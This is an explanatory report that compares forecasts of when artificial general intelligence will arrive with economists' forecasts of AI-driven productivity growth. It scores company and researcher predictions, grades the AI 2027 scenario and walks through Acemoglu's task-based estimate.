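# Near-term AGI claims and near-term productivity claims: how forecasts of artificial general intelligence are assessed

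## What do forecasts of AGI and of AI productivity gains predict?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that does most economically valuable cognitive work at least as well as people. A forecast of AGI, which forecasters call a timeline, is a date or, better, a spread of probability over dates. For example, a forecaster might give a 50% chance that AGI exists by 2035. A forecast of AI's effect on labour productivity, which is real output per hour worked, is a rate. A forecaster might predict that AI will add half a percentage point to yearly productivity growth over the next ten years.

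AGI could exist in one company's data centre without having any customers. Productivity rises only when many firms produce more per hour with tools they have bought and learned to use, a process economists call diffusion. People often conflate the two in public debate. Some argue that growth will soon jump because AGI is close, while others argue that AGI must be far off because growth has not jumped. Both inferences depend on an assumption about how quickly and fully an AI system's abilities turn into output.

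### Output per hour

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?*, explains the two standard measures using firms that dig trenches. At one firm, ten workers dig a mile a day by hand. At another, two workers with an excavator dig the same length, so their labour productivity is five times as high. But the excavator costs as much as eight workers, so both firms use the same total inputs for the same output, and their total factor productivity (TFP) is equal. A third firm, also with two workers and an excavator, digs a mile and a half a day, so its TFP is 50% higher. The difference may come from better scheduling or more skilled operators, which are hard to count.

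The bureau's handbook chapter, *Office of Productivity and Technology*, ties the measures together in an approximate equation:

growth in output per hour ≈ TFP growth + (capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour) + (labour's share × growth in the skill and experience of the workforce)

A country that builds data centres fast enough can therefore raise its labour productivity through the capital term without any growth in TFP. The choice of measure also changes how large a forecast looks. One OECD forecast for the United States, collected in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025), puts AI's contribution at 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year in TFP, and the same forecast puts it at 0.4 to 0.9 points in labour productivity.

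Over the long run, it matters more whether AI raises productivity once or raises its growth rate permanently. Suppose output per hour would grow by 2% a year without AI, and firms adopt AI over ten years, making the economy 10% more productive than it would otherwise have been. Growth runs at about 3% for those ten years, then falls back to 2%. The economy keeps the 10% gain, which economists call a level effect. If AI instead raised the growth rate permanently by one percentage point, that would be a growth effect. In either case, an hour of work that produced $100 at the start would produce about $134 after ten years. After thirty years, it would produce about $199 with the level effect and $243 with the growth effect. So no one could tell from a decade of good productivity figures alone which of the two was under way.

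Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, use the light bulb as an example of a level effect, a one-time rise in productivity. It let people work more safely and see what they were doing, but the extra growth stopped once every workplace had one. The electric dynamo raised growth for longer, because factories kept finding new layouts and processes that used it and the technology itself kept improving. The compound microscope made research cheaper, which can raise growth for longer still. The paper finds traits of both the dynamo and the microscope in generative AI. It adds that economies have historically taken a long time to absorb such technologies.

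Whether a forecast shows a one-time rise in output or lastingly faster growth can depend on whether its model includes AI's effect on innovation. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon 2025), a projection from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, finds nearly a pure level effect. US output is 1.5% higher by 2035 and 3.7% higher by 2075, while the boost to annual growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032 and later fades to under 0.04. Arnon acknowledges that the model leaves out any effect of AI on innovation. A 2023 projection by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek, also in Cunningham's collection, includes that effect. If AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive, and cognitive work is 60% of the economy, output rises by 18% over ten years. They then add one percentage point a year of extra growth from faster invention. With both effects,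 output nearly doubles in twenty years, compared with growth of about a third in the baseline.

### What counts as AGI

"AGI" has no agreed threshold. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list eight definitions in use in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND. The most familiar, from OpenAI's charter, is highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. 吴 (2026) notes in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, an article on the Chinese site Huxiu, that this definition requires breadth, superiority to people and autonomy, but not consciousness or humanlike thought. It does not specify which work counts or how much of it is "most".

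High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the usual term in surveys of researchers, is ambiguous in another way. One definition requires machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The largest survey's definition requires machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour applies the second standard to occupations instead of tasks. Some recent forecasters use "top-human-expert-dominating AI", which must match or exceed the best professionals at virtually all cognitive work. That is much harder than matching an average employee, but it excludes physical work such as plumbing and surgery, which full automation of labour includes.

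Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI in 2016 as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters often turn this into a number, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. A forecast of transformative AI in that sense includes an enormous productivity gain by definition, while the other definitions leave the economic effect open.

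Claims that AGI has already arrived are vague in the same way. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive and OpenAI's president both said AGI was here or probably here, but neither gave a definition or a test, as the AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

### How far the definition moves the date

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. The survey ran in autumn 2023. Each respondent who was asked a timing question gave three pairs, each a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

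The survey asked some respondents about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which requires machines that can do every task without human help, and do it better and at lower cost than people. Their averaged forecast reached a 50% probability in 2047. It asked others about full automation of labour, which is achieved when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers. Their averaged forecast reached a 50% probability in 2116.

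The 69-year gap is hard to defend as a considered opinion. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, or perhaps one complicated task, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. Yet the 2016 and 2022 surveys also found gaps of more than sixty years. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to full automation of labour requiring economic deployment as well as capability. The questionnaire does not support this explanation, since both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". Grace and colleagues suspect that framing affected the answers. They also note that only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, and that the labour question followed others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, which may have made people think about the hard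 cases. Some respondents may have considered adoption despite the instruction.

The wording of the question changed the answers even when the definition stayed the same. The half of respondents who named the year in which HLMI would reach a given probability put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while the half who gave probabilities for given years put it 34 years away.

Forecasts in an older survey are sensitive to definitions in a more reasonable way. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent gave even odds that AI would be able to do 90% of the tasks people are paid for within 25 years, and 99% within 50. The longer wait for 99% is at least coherent, because the remaining tasks may well be the hardest. Two forecasters can therefore hold the same view of AI but name dates a generation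 apart if one requires it to do "most" work and the other requires "all" of it.

The dates in these surveys are too sensitive to question wording to take at face value. Changes between surveys that ask the same question are more informative, because the effects of wording largely cancel out. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116.

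### From a capability to a measurable effect

Forecasters who agree on the definition of AGI can still be predicting the dates of different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. In the first, an AI system has the capability, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when firms build the capability into widely used products and ways of working. Societal transformation begins when the effects on productivity, jobs or national security become large enough to measure.

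AI researchers mostly forecast when a capability will exist, and economists mostly forecast its measurable effects. So a researcher who says "AGI by 2030" and an economist who expects no major effect on the labour market until 2045 can both be right. They disagree only if one of them thinks fifteen years is too long or too short a gap between AGI and that effect.

The history of electricity gives some idea of that length. In American manufacturing, its productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted it. Against this, Sarma and colleagues point out that software spreads almost instantly over the internet and that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. That growth shows how quickly people can start using an AI system, but the lag with electricity came after adoption, while factories were changing how they worked. A quick launch does not shorten that kind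 of lag. Sarma and colleagues also suggest that sufficiently capable AI might shorten it by helping with its own deployment, but no past technology offers a test of the idea.

### Four combinations

The date of AGI and the size of the near-term productivity gain are separate questions, so a forecaster can combine the answers in four ways. In the table, "near" means within about ten years, and a "large" gain adds at least one percentage point to yearly growth in labour productivity over the same period. That would be a big change for the United States, where labour productivity has grown by an average of just over 2% a year since 1947.

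| | Small productivity gain | Large productivity gain |
|---|---|---|
| **AGI near** | Forecasters who expect slow adoption or stubborn bottlenecks | Builders of models in which AI replaces most labour, including research |
| **AGI distant, or left out** | Economists who add up cost savings on the tasks AI can do now | Economists who compare AI with electricity or the personal computer |

When people talk about an AI revolution, most have in mind near-term AGI combined with a large productivity gain. In the growth models that Cunningham lists, this combination produces growth rates unlike any in modern economic history: about 18% a year in a 2024 model by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, if AI automates all work within twenty years, and about 30% a year by 2035 in a 2025 model from the research group Epoch AI. These figures mostly describe what would happen if automation went that far. Ege Erdil,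 the lead author of the Epoch model, has said that he does not expect 30% growth in the next ten years. Korinek also helped to write the far milder 2023 projection, which does not contradict his 2024 model because the two start from different assumptions about the technology.

That 2023 projection and an estimate by the bank Goldman Sachs both forecast a large gain without AGI. Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could add about 1.5 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth for ten years once businesses have widely adopted it. The bank assumed AI that can handle moderately difficult tasks, and no robots. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) projects a productivity gain of roughly 20% over a decade by extrapolating from experiments in which consultants, data analysts and managers worked with language models. None of these forecasts requires a machine that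 can do most jobs, only a tool that speeds up a large share of office work.

Economists who multiply the share of tasks that AI can profitably do by the cost saving on each typically predict small productivity gains without AGI. The best-known estimate, published by Daron Acemoglu in 2024, is that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth. Arnon uses the same framework. Such forecasts generally leave AGI out without arguing that it is far away. If AGI did arrive in 2030, their inputs would no longer describe the technology and would need to be replaced.

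The remaining combination, AGI soon but only a small productivity gain, sounds like a contradiction to many people who work on AI. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) divides the debate into "transformationalists", who think AGI is on the way and will remake society, and "skeptics", who doubt that AI will live up to such expectations. That division has no obvious place for someone who expects AGI but doubts that it will cause economic upheaval. One such person is Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who expects AGI to blend into existing growth so smoothly that nobody will find the turning point afterwards, as 吴 reports. A March 2026 speech from the ECB (2026) gives one possible mechanism, in which tasks and industries that prove hard to automate act as weakest links and hold back the whole economy.

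The fullest evidence on how forecasters combine the two questions comes from Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They asked economists, AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with an outstanding record of accurate prediction) to forecast the US economy, first according to their actual beliefs and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, which goes beyond AGI as defined above. AI counted as having an ability only if it could use it as cheaply and reliably as a person.

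Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance and the moderate one 47%, but their median forecast for GDP growth was 2.5% a year, close to the recent average. These forecasts are easy to reconcile, since AI in the moderate scenario still falls short of AGI. More surprisingly, even under the rapid scenario, the median economist expected growth of only 3.3% a year over 2025–2029 and 3.5% over 2045–2049. Delay can explain the first figure, because AI that matures around 2030 would barely affect average growth before then. It is a weaker explanation for the second, about fifteen years later. Many economists cited lags lasting decades, but they also pointed to an ageing population, trade wars, and limits on energy and chips. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, adds that several doubted whether a rich country could sustain double-digit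 growth, since none ever has.

GDP growth somewhat understates the productivity gain these economists expected. In the rapid scenario, they also expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 59.1% in 2030 to 55% in 2050. Other things equal, that cuts hours worked by a little over a third of a percent a year, so output per hour must grow faster than output. They forecast total factor productivity (TFP) growth of 2.5% a year in the late 2040s under this scenario, compared with 1.5% in their unconditional forecast. An extra percentage point a year is large compared with the gains in the table, but very small compared with the 18% and 30% in the AGI growth models.

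Researchers disagree about why growth forecasts vary so widely. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) traces the spread in published estimates largely to whether forecasters expect AGI, which AI researchers do and most economists do not. Karger and colleagues attribute a similar view to Cunningham, but their own survey data suggest otherwise. Differing beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy explained more of the variation in long-run forecasts than differing beliefs about AI progress. Both accounts may be right about their own material, since economists who publish a model of AGI have usually chosen the subject because they take AGI seriously, whereas the survey asked everyone about the same hypothetical AI systems. For growth in the late 2040s under the survey's rapid scenario, the median AI expert forecast 5.3%, while the typical range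 among economists was 1% to 7%.

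## What was promised, and what happened by the dates given?

Several well-known AGI forecasts gave dates that have now arrived or are only months away. Scoring such a forecast requires a deadline, an event that outsiders can recognise and, ideally, a probability, but most of the well-known ones give only a deadline.

### Dates from the AI companies

In March 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, responded to a White House request for advice on AI policy. In its formal submission, Anthropic (2025) wrote that "powerful AI" systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". The public summary was firmer, stating "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", and credited the view to a 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei (2026) described that essay more cautiously in *The Adolescence of Technology*, recalling that he had written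 that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, or "considerably further out".

The bar for powerful AI is higher than for AGI as defined here. Powerful AI must match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use every interface a remote worker uses, work on its own for days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025 at the AI safety research group Redwood Research, turns this into three testable abilities: running AI research with virtually no human help, doing nearly all the remote work in most scientific fields, and doing the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. If AI plainly has none of these abilities by the start of July 2027, the forecast has failed.

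That leaves it open for now, though the first ability was still missing at the end of November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described AI as "surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain". But he also wrote that AI could not yet build its own successors without human intervention, though it might be able to "in the near future" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

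Amodei has also given other dates. In March 2025, he told the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, that he was 70 to 80% confident that AI would be as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across many fields in two, three or "maybe four years" (transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). In June 2026, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws held for "only a year or two longer". The deadline could therefore be early 2027, the middle of 2028 or March 2029. The 2025 forecast is the easiest to score because he gave a probability.

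At the same event, Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve. Those periods ended in September 2025 and March 2026. He did not say whose code he meant. As a claim about all programmers, the forecast failed. At the AI companies, the 90% forecast came true late. Redwood Research judged in late 2025 that it had not been met, and Anthropic put Claude's share of the company's code above 90% in September 2026, a year after the first deadline.

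Economists would have learned little from this forecast even if it had been correct. Redwood Research estimated that AI was probably writing most of the code that Anthropic's engineers committed in late 2025, yet some of those engineers reported that it sped them up by only 20 to 40%. Typing code was never most of a programmer's job, and Amodei made a similar point in the talk when he said that programmers would still have to decide what to build and whether the design was secure.

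In *Reflections*, a blog post from January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". Agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps on their own, did arrive. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), a scorecard from a forecasting group, cites a report from September 2025 that Anthropic's coding agent was already earning at a rate of over $500 million a year. The scorecard also found that general assistants, which do things like book a trip or order dinner, had struggled to attract users. It is unclear whether company output changed "materially", because Altman gave no measure of it.

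Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, posted in March 2024 that AI would probably be "smarter than any single human next year". No such system existed by the end of 2025, unless being smarter at some things is enough, and Musk has since given a new date of the end of 2026, now weeks away. On a strict reading, his prediction fails if any person still does even one mental task better than AI, and by Amodei's account AI research still includes such tasks.

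The most detailed of these early forecasts came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", meaning models that could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. That date is still a year away. He also expected models to outpace college graduates by 2025 or 2026. That looks about right on tests of office work, where one leading model scored about 83% in 2026, although a test leaves out much of what a graduate's job involves. Investment has exceeded his projections. Revenue was behind in spring 2026, when the highest count was about $60 billion a year, compared with the $100 billion he had sketched. His clearest miss was predicting that openly available models would fade. By mid-2026, the best of them trailed the leading closed models by only three to six months.

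All four men stood to gain money or influence by being believed. In the document containing its forecast, Anthropic also asks the government to tighten controls on chip exports and to aim for 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027. Both requests are easier to justify if powerful AI is close. But in the same document Anthropic asks the government to develop ways to test AI models, including its own, for security risks, which is an odd request if the forecast is only a sales pitch. A forecaster's interest is a reason to want precise wording and early checkpoints, but it can't show that the forecast is wrong.

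### What the sceptics predicted

Sceptics' forecasts can be just as hard to score. In January 2025 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus correctly predicted that there would be no AGI that year, contradicting Musk. He also predicted that agents would be hyped all year but would stay far from reliable, except perhaps in very narrow uses. Altman and Marcus could both claim 2025 as a success, because Altman could count programming as a change in the workforce while Marcus could count it as a narrow use. Marcus's "very narrow" is as open to interpretation as Altman's "materially", and Marcus also has a reputation at stake, as a critic known for doubting today's methods.

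Redwood Research gave a more exact forecast in a post that put the probability of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, mainly because the measured trends pointed to a later date. The main trend came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Extending this trend to the end of 2026 gave a time horizon of 16 hours. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), METR reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new and harder set of tasks, so the sceptical extrapolation was too slow.

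The 6% forecast may still turn out well. Redwood Research also worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027 to see what would have to happen first. By September 2026, AI would have to succeed more often than not at engineering tasks that take a decent engineer many months. Redwood guesses that time horizons on real engineering work inside AI companies are about half of METR's figures, so a METR figure of 27 hours would correspond to about 14 hours. Unreleased models may do better, but probably not dozens of times better. Progress in 2026 was faster than the sceptic's trend line but far slower than Anthropic's date seemed to require.

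The post assumes that Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%, while Redwood Research's estimate was 6%. If powerful AI doesn't arrive in time, the likelihood ratio will favour Redwood by about 1.9 (94 to 50). If it does, the ratio will favour Anthropic by about 8 (50 to 6). A miss would therefore be fairly weak evidence against Anthropic's general view, and a hit would be strong evidence for it. The post itself warns readers against drawing too much from one failed forecast, and it gives Anthropic some credit for publishing a date at all.

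The forecasting company FutureSearch contributed to the forecasts behind AI 2027, a well-known scenario from April 2025, and was the most cautious of the groups involved. Its median date for a "superhuman coder" was 2032. The term means an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. No one can confirm this forecast before the early 2030s, but a superhuman coder in 2027 would be strong evidence against it.

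### Grading AI 2027

AI 2027 itself is easier to score, because it has many checkpoints. The AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote it as a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain. The company's AI takes over coding early in 2027 and improves itself to superintelligence within the year. Its authors did not expect events to match the story in detail. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland, a co-author, explains that a detailed story is less likely to be true than a vague one, but gives people specific claims to examine. The dates were close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the writing began.

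The project's grading method is to write down a concrete path, compare each measured quantity with it as time passes, and then stretch or shrink the rest of the forecast to match. The comparison produces a pace multiplier. At 1x, a quantity is moving as fast as it did in the scenario, and at 0.5x, half as fast. OpenAI's valuation is a rough example. It was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reached $500 billion in June. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, so two months of scenario progress took six, a pace of about a third.

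In February 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that overall progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace its scenario predicted. Revenue was slightly ahead, with OpenAI at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. Growth in computing power was mostly on schedule. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software faults, were well behind. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%.

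Research uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software work at AI companies, was also behind, because the graders had lowered their estimate of uplift in early 2025 since writing the scenario. Their new estimate for the end of 2025 was close to their old estimate for the beginning. The tools had improved, but from a lower starting point than the scenario assumed, which a pace multiplier does not capture well.

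The result for time horizons depends heavily on which prediction the graders use. Horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace expected from a typical run of the project's 2025 model in which superhuman coders arrive in March 2027, but at 0.66 times the pace of the erroneous curve that the project had published alongside the scenario.

The result also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 measured predictions concerned computing power. If every prediction counts equally, the mean pace is 75% and the median 84%. If the predictions are first grouped into categories, so that computing power counts only once, the result falls to between 58% and 66%. The project preferred the lower, grouped figure. It reasoned, sensibly, that the main uncertainty about AI timelines is what a given amount of computing power will achieve, so the amount itself should not dominate the average.

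Many of the unmeasured predictions held up too, but some were easy to get right. The scenario described how companies train a model to follow a written specification, and the graders admit this was already true when they published it. The scenario put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the real gap between the leading American companies was two months at most.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, regraded the scenario in August and found that events were moving at 70 to 90% of its pace. Progress may have sped up, but the set of graded predictions had also changed. The AI Futures Project had dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench, where the result had been poor, and the computing-power predictions for late 2025, which had mostly been on schedule. Uplift was still well behind the scenario. The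 biggest error was in public attention, since the poll chosen to track it showed no rise. The graders thought that the scenario's account of early 2026, which centred on the automation of coding, had held up very well. They considered its account of mid-2026 less accurate, since China had apparently not merged its AI projects into one national effort.

The project converts a pace of progress into a date by stretching the scenario's timeline. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder milestone, when a leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than its coding AI, would arrive in mid-2027. At 60%, it would arrive in early 2028. The method's weak point is that it assumes one pace for the whole scenario. The early chapters of AI 2027 mostly continue trends that many people expected, while the later ones depend on AI speeding up its own development, so accuracy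 in the early chapters is only modest evidence for the later ones.

### The 2025 forecasting survey

One scenario reflects the views of a few authors, but the website AI Digest surveyed 421 people, asking them to forecast where a set of measures would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the answers. Most respondents had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so the group as a whole expected fast progress.

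| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
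| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The table shows that respondents overestimated one benchmark score, were nearly exact on two and underestimated two. They also underestimated revenue, which was almost twice what they forecast. These results don't support the assumption, sometimes made, that enthusiasts overestimate benchmark scores and then find the economic results disappointing.

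Part of that miss came from an outdated starting figure, because the $4.7 billion relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the correct figure would have given only about $19 billion. Revenue actually grew nearly fivefold. Revenue measures what customers paid for AI, not its effect on their productivity, and their output per hour could have risen by more than that or not at all.

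Respondents' forecasts were less accurate for some risks. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers from medium to high, which it did. Some had argued that AI companies would avoid reporting such results because they would bring scrutiny, and the same argument led people to make wrong forecasts about Cybench.

Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 made bolder benchmark forecasts than the others, but the two groups were about equally accurate, with no statistically significant difference. Epoch AI suggests one reason why benchmark results settle so little between them. Someone can expect scores to rise quickly and still think AGI is decades away if they believe benchmarks capture only a small part of what work requires. Epoch AI sees how much benchmarks capture as a crucial difference between Lifland, whose median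 was then around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued for timelines of several decades.

### A prize problem, fourteen years early

Long-range forecasting questions rarely produce a result within two years, but one asked in 2025 did. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked specialists how likely AI was to solve, by 2040, one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems in mathematics that each carry a million-dollar reward. A quarter of the experts said 81% or more, and a quarter said 30% or less. An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026. The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, is perhaps the best known of the seven.

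The experts who gave the highest probabilities did better, but by less than it seems. Someone who said 81% gave this outcome 2.7 times the probability of someone who said 30%. That difference matters, but it is far from enough to decide whom to trust about AGI. Both groups did poorly on timing. If each expert had spread the probability evenly over the years from 2026 to 2040, the optimist would have given about 5% to a solution in 2026, and the pessimist 2%. Most people expect progress to build up over time, so their real figures for 2026 were probably even lower.

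The proof also meets one condition in Amodei's 2024 description of powerful AI, which, as Redwood Research quotes it, included the ability to "prove unsolved mathematical theorems". The same sentence listed writing extremely good novels and writing difficult software from scratch, and the rest of the description required long stretches of independent work in most professions. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof, so the result is not a measure of how soon AI will run an accounts department.

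### Why the dates moved out and back

Forecasters lengthened their timelines in 2025 and shortened them in 2026. The best record is the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which lists Kokotajlo's and Lifland's past median forecasts for AGI. AGI here has a stricter meaning, AI that dominates top human experts, and some of the older entries are converted from forecasts of slightly different events.

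| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Several newspapers exaggerated the change in 2025 by reporting that Kokotajlo had pushed AGI back from 2027. They were comparing the single year he had thought most likely with his new median, the date by which he gave AGI a 50% chance. His median was already 2028 when the scenario appeared, and Lifland's was 2031.

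A forecaster who can predict the direction of the next revision should make it now, so a sound forecaster's revisions should go in both directions over the years. Lifland's record up to 2025 looks poor by this standard, because his median moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025. In 2021 he had deliberately leaned towards late dates because he thought people who work on AI safety are prone to expect AGI soon. This correction was probably too strong, and a year later he wrote that he had "badly underestimated" progress on two benchmarks.

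Forecasters moved their dates later in 2025 for mixed reasons. Kokotajlo was persuaded by an argument about the gaps between benchmark performance and real engineering, and he suspected that a slowdown in one kind of AI training had shaped his intuitions. In July 2025, Lifland moved his median two years later, citing corrections to the project's forecasting model and a METR experiment in which programmers took longer when they could use AI tools. The experiment was new evidence, but the corrections fixed a mistake and would have been needed whatever AI had done that summer.

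The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the turn back towards earlier dates. Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. New models had kept up the fast growth in time horizons, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. This is how forecasts should be updated, since the project had named time horizons in advance as a measure to watch.

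Kokotajlo also moved his forecast because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. He had thought that an Automated Coder would need a time horizon of three years at an 80% success rate, and he lowered this to one year. If horizons double every four months, that change brings the forecast forward by a little over six months, perhaps a third of his total shift. His general impression of the model may well have been right, but nobody can check it the way they can check a doubling time.

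FutureSearch's forecast does seem to have followed the news, though it moved by only a year. *AI 2027 Update* (2026) changed its forecaster's date for the superhuman coder from 2032 to 2031. The post cites the METR trend but gives more attention to two events that resembled the AI 2027 scenario, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon and the release of an Anthropic model whose hacking skills had emerged as a side effect of better coding. The hacking skills are fair evidence about capability, but the dispute is harder to count as evidence for an earlier date. FutureSearch had originally expected a slower path than AI 2027 partly because of government interference, so a clash with the government might just as well have supported the later date.

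The latest change is the largest. In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. METR then estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of AI 2027. All of them now expect an AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected such an AI soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

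The new evidence justified a large revision because it concerned the quantity on which the later chapters of AI 2027 depend. But the revision rests heavily on one estimate, and METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Research uplift had been among the scenario's worst-graded predictions only three months earlier. The revision's authors wrote that they had published quickly because the matter was urgent, and that the modelling might contain errors, which they thought very unlikely to change the main conclusion.

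These newer forecasts will be harder to score. Since August the AI Futures Project has forecast what will happen if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. If companies or governments do slow down and a date is missed, someone will have to work out how much of the delay was deliberate before judging the forecast. So far, deliberate slowdowns have had a tiny effect. Anthropic announced on 30 November that it was delaying a major training run by six weeks, which Lifland estimates will delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

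## How large a productivity gain do economists expect?

Most economists who estimate AI's effect on productivity start with the work people do now, ask how much of it AI can make cheaper, and add up the savings. Their estimates range from less than 0.1 to almost 2 percentage points of extra growth a year. Most of that spread comes from using different inputs in essentially the same formula.

### The task-based calculation

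The formula rests on Hulten's theorem, a standard result in growth accounting. If a task makes up 5% of the economy and its cost falls by 10%, the economy can produce about 0.5% more from the same labour and capital. Adding this up over every task that AI affects gives:

TFP gain ≈ share of the economy's tasks exposed to AI × share of those where using AI is profitable × average cost saving on them

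The best-known version of this calculation is by Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which first circulated in 2024. He took each input from existing research. For exposure he used 19.9%, from a study of the tasks that a language model such as GPT-4 could help people finish in half the time or less. For profitability he used a study of computer vision, which found that at current costs American firms would save money by automating only 23% of the visual tasks that AI could do. Multiplying the two percentages gives 4.6% of the economy.

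The cost saving comes from two experiments, one with customer service staff and one with professionals doing writing tasks. AI raised productivity by 14% in the first and 40% in the second, and the average is 27%. But AI saves only labour, which makes up a little over half the cost of these tasks, so the saving on the whole cost is 14.4%. The result is:

4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year

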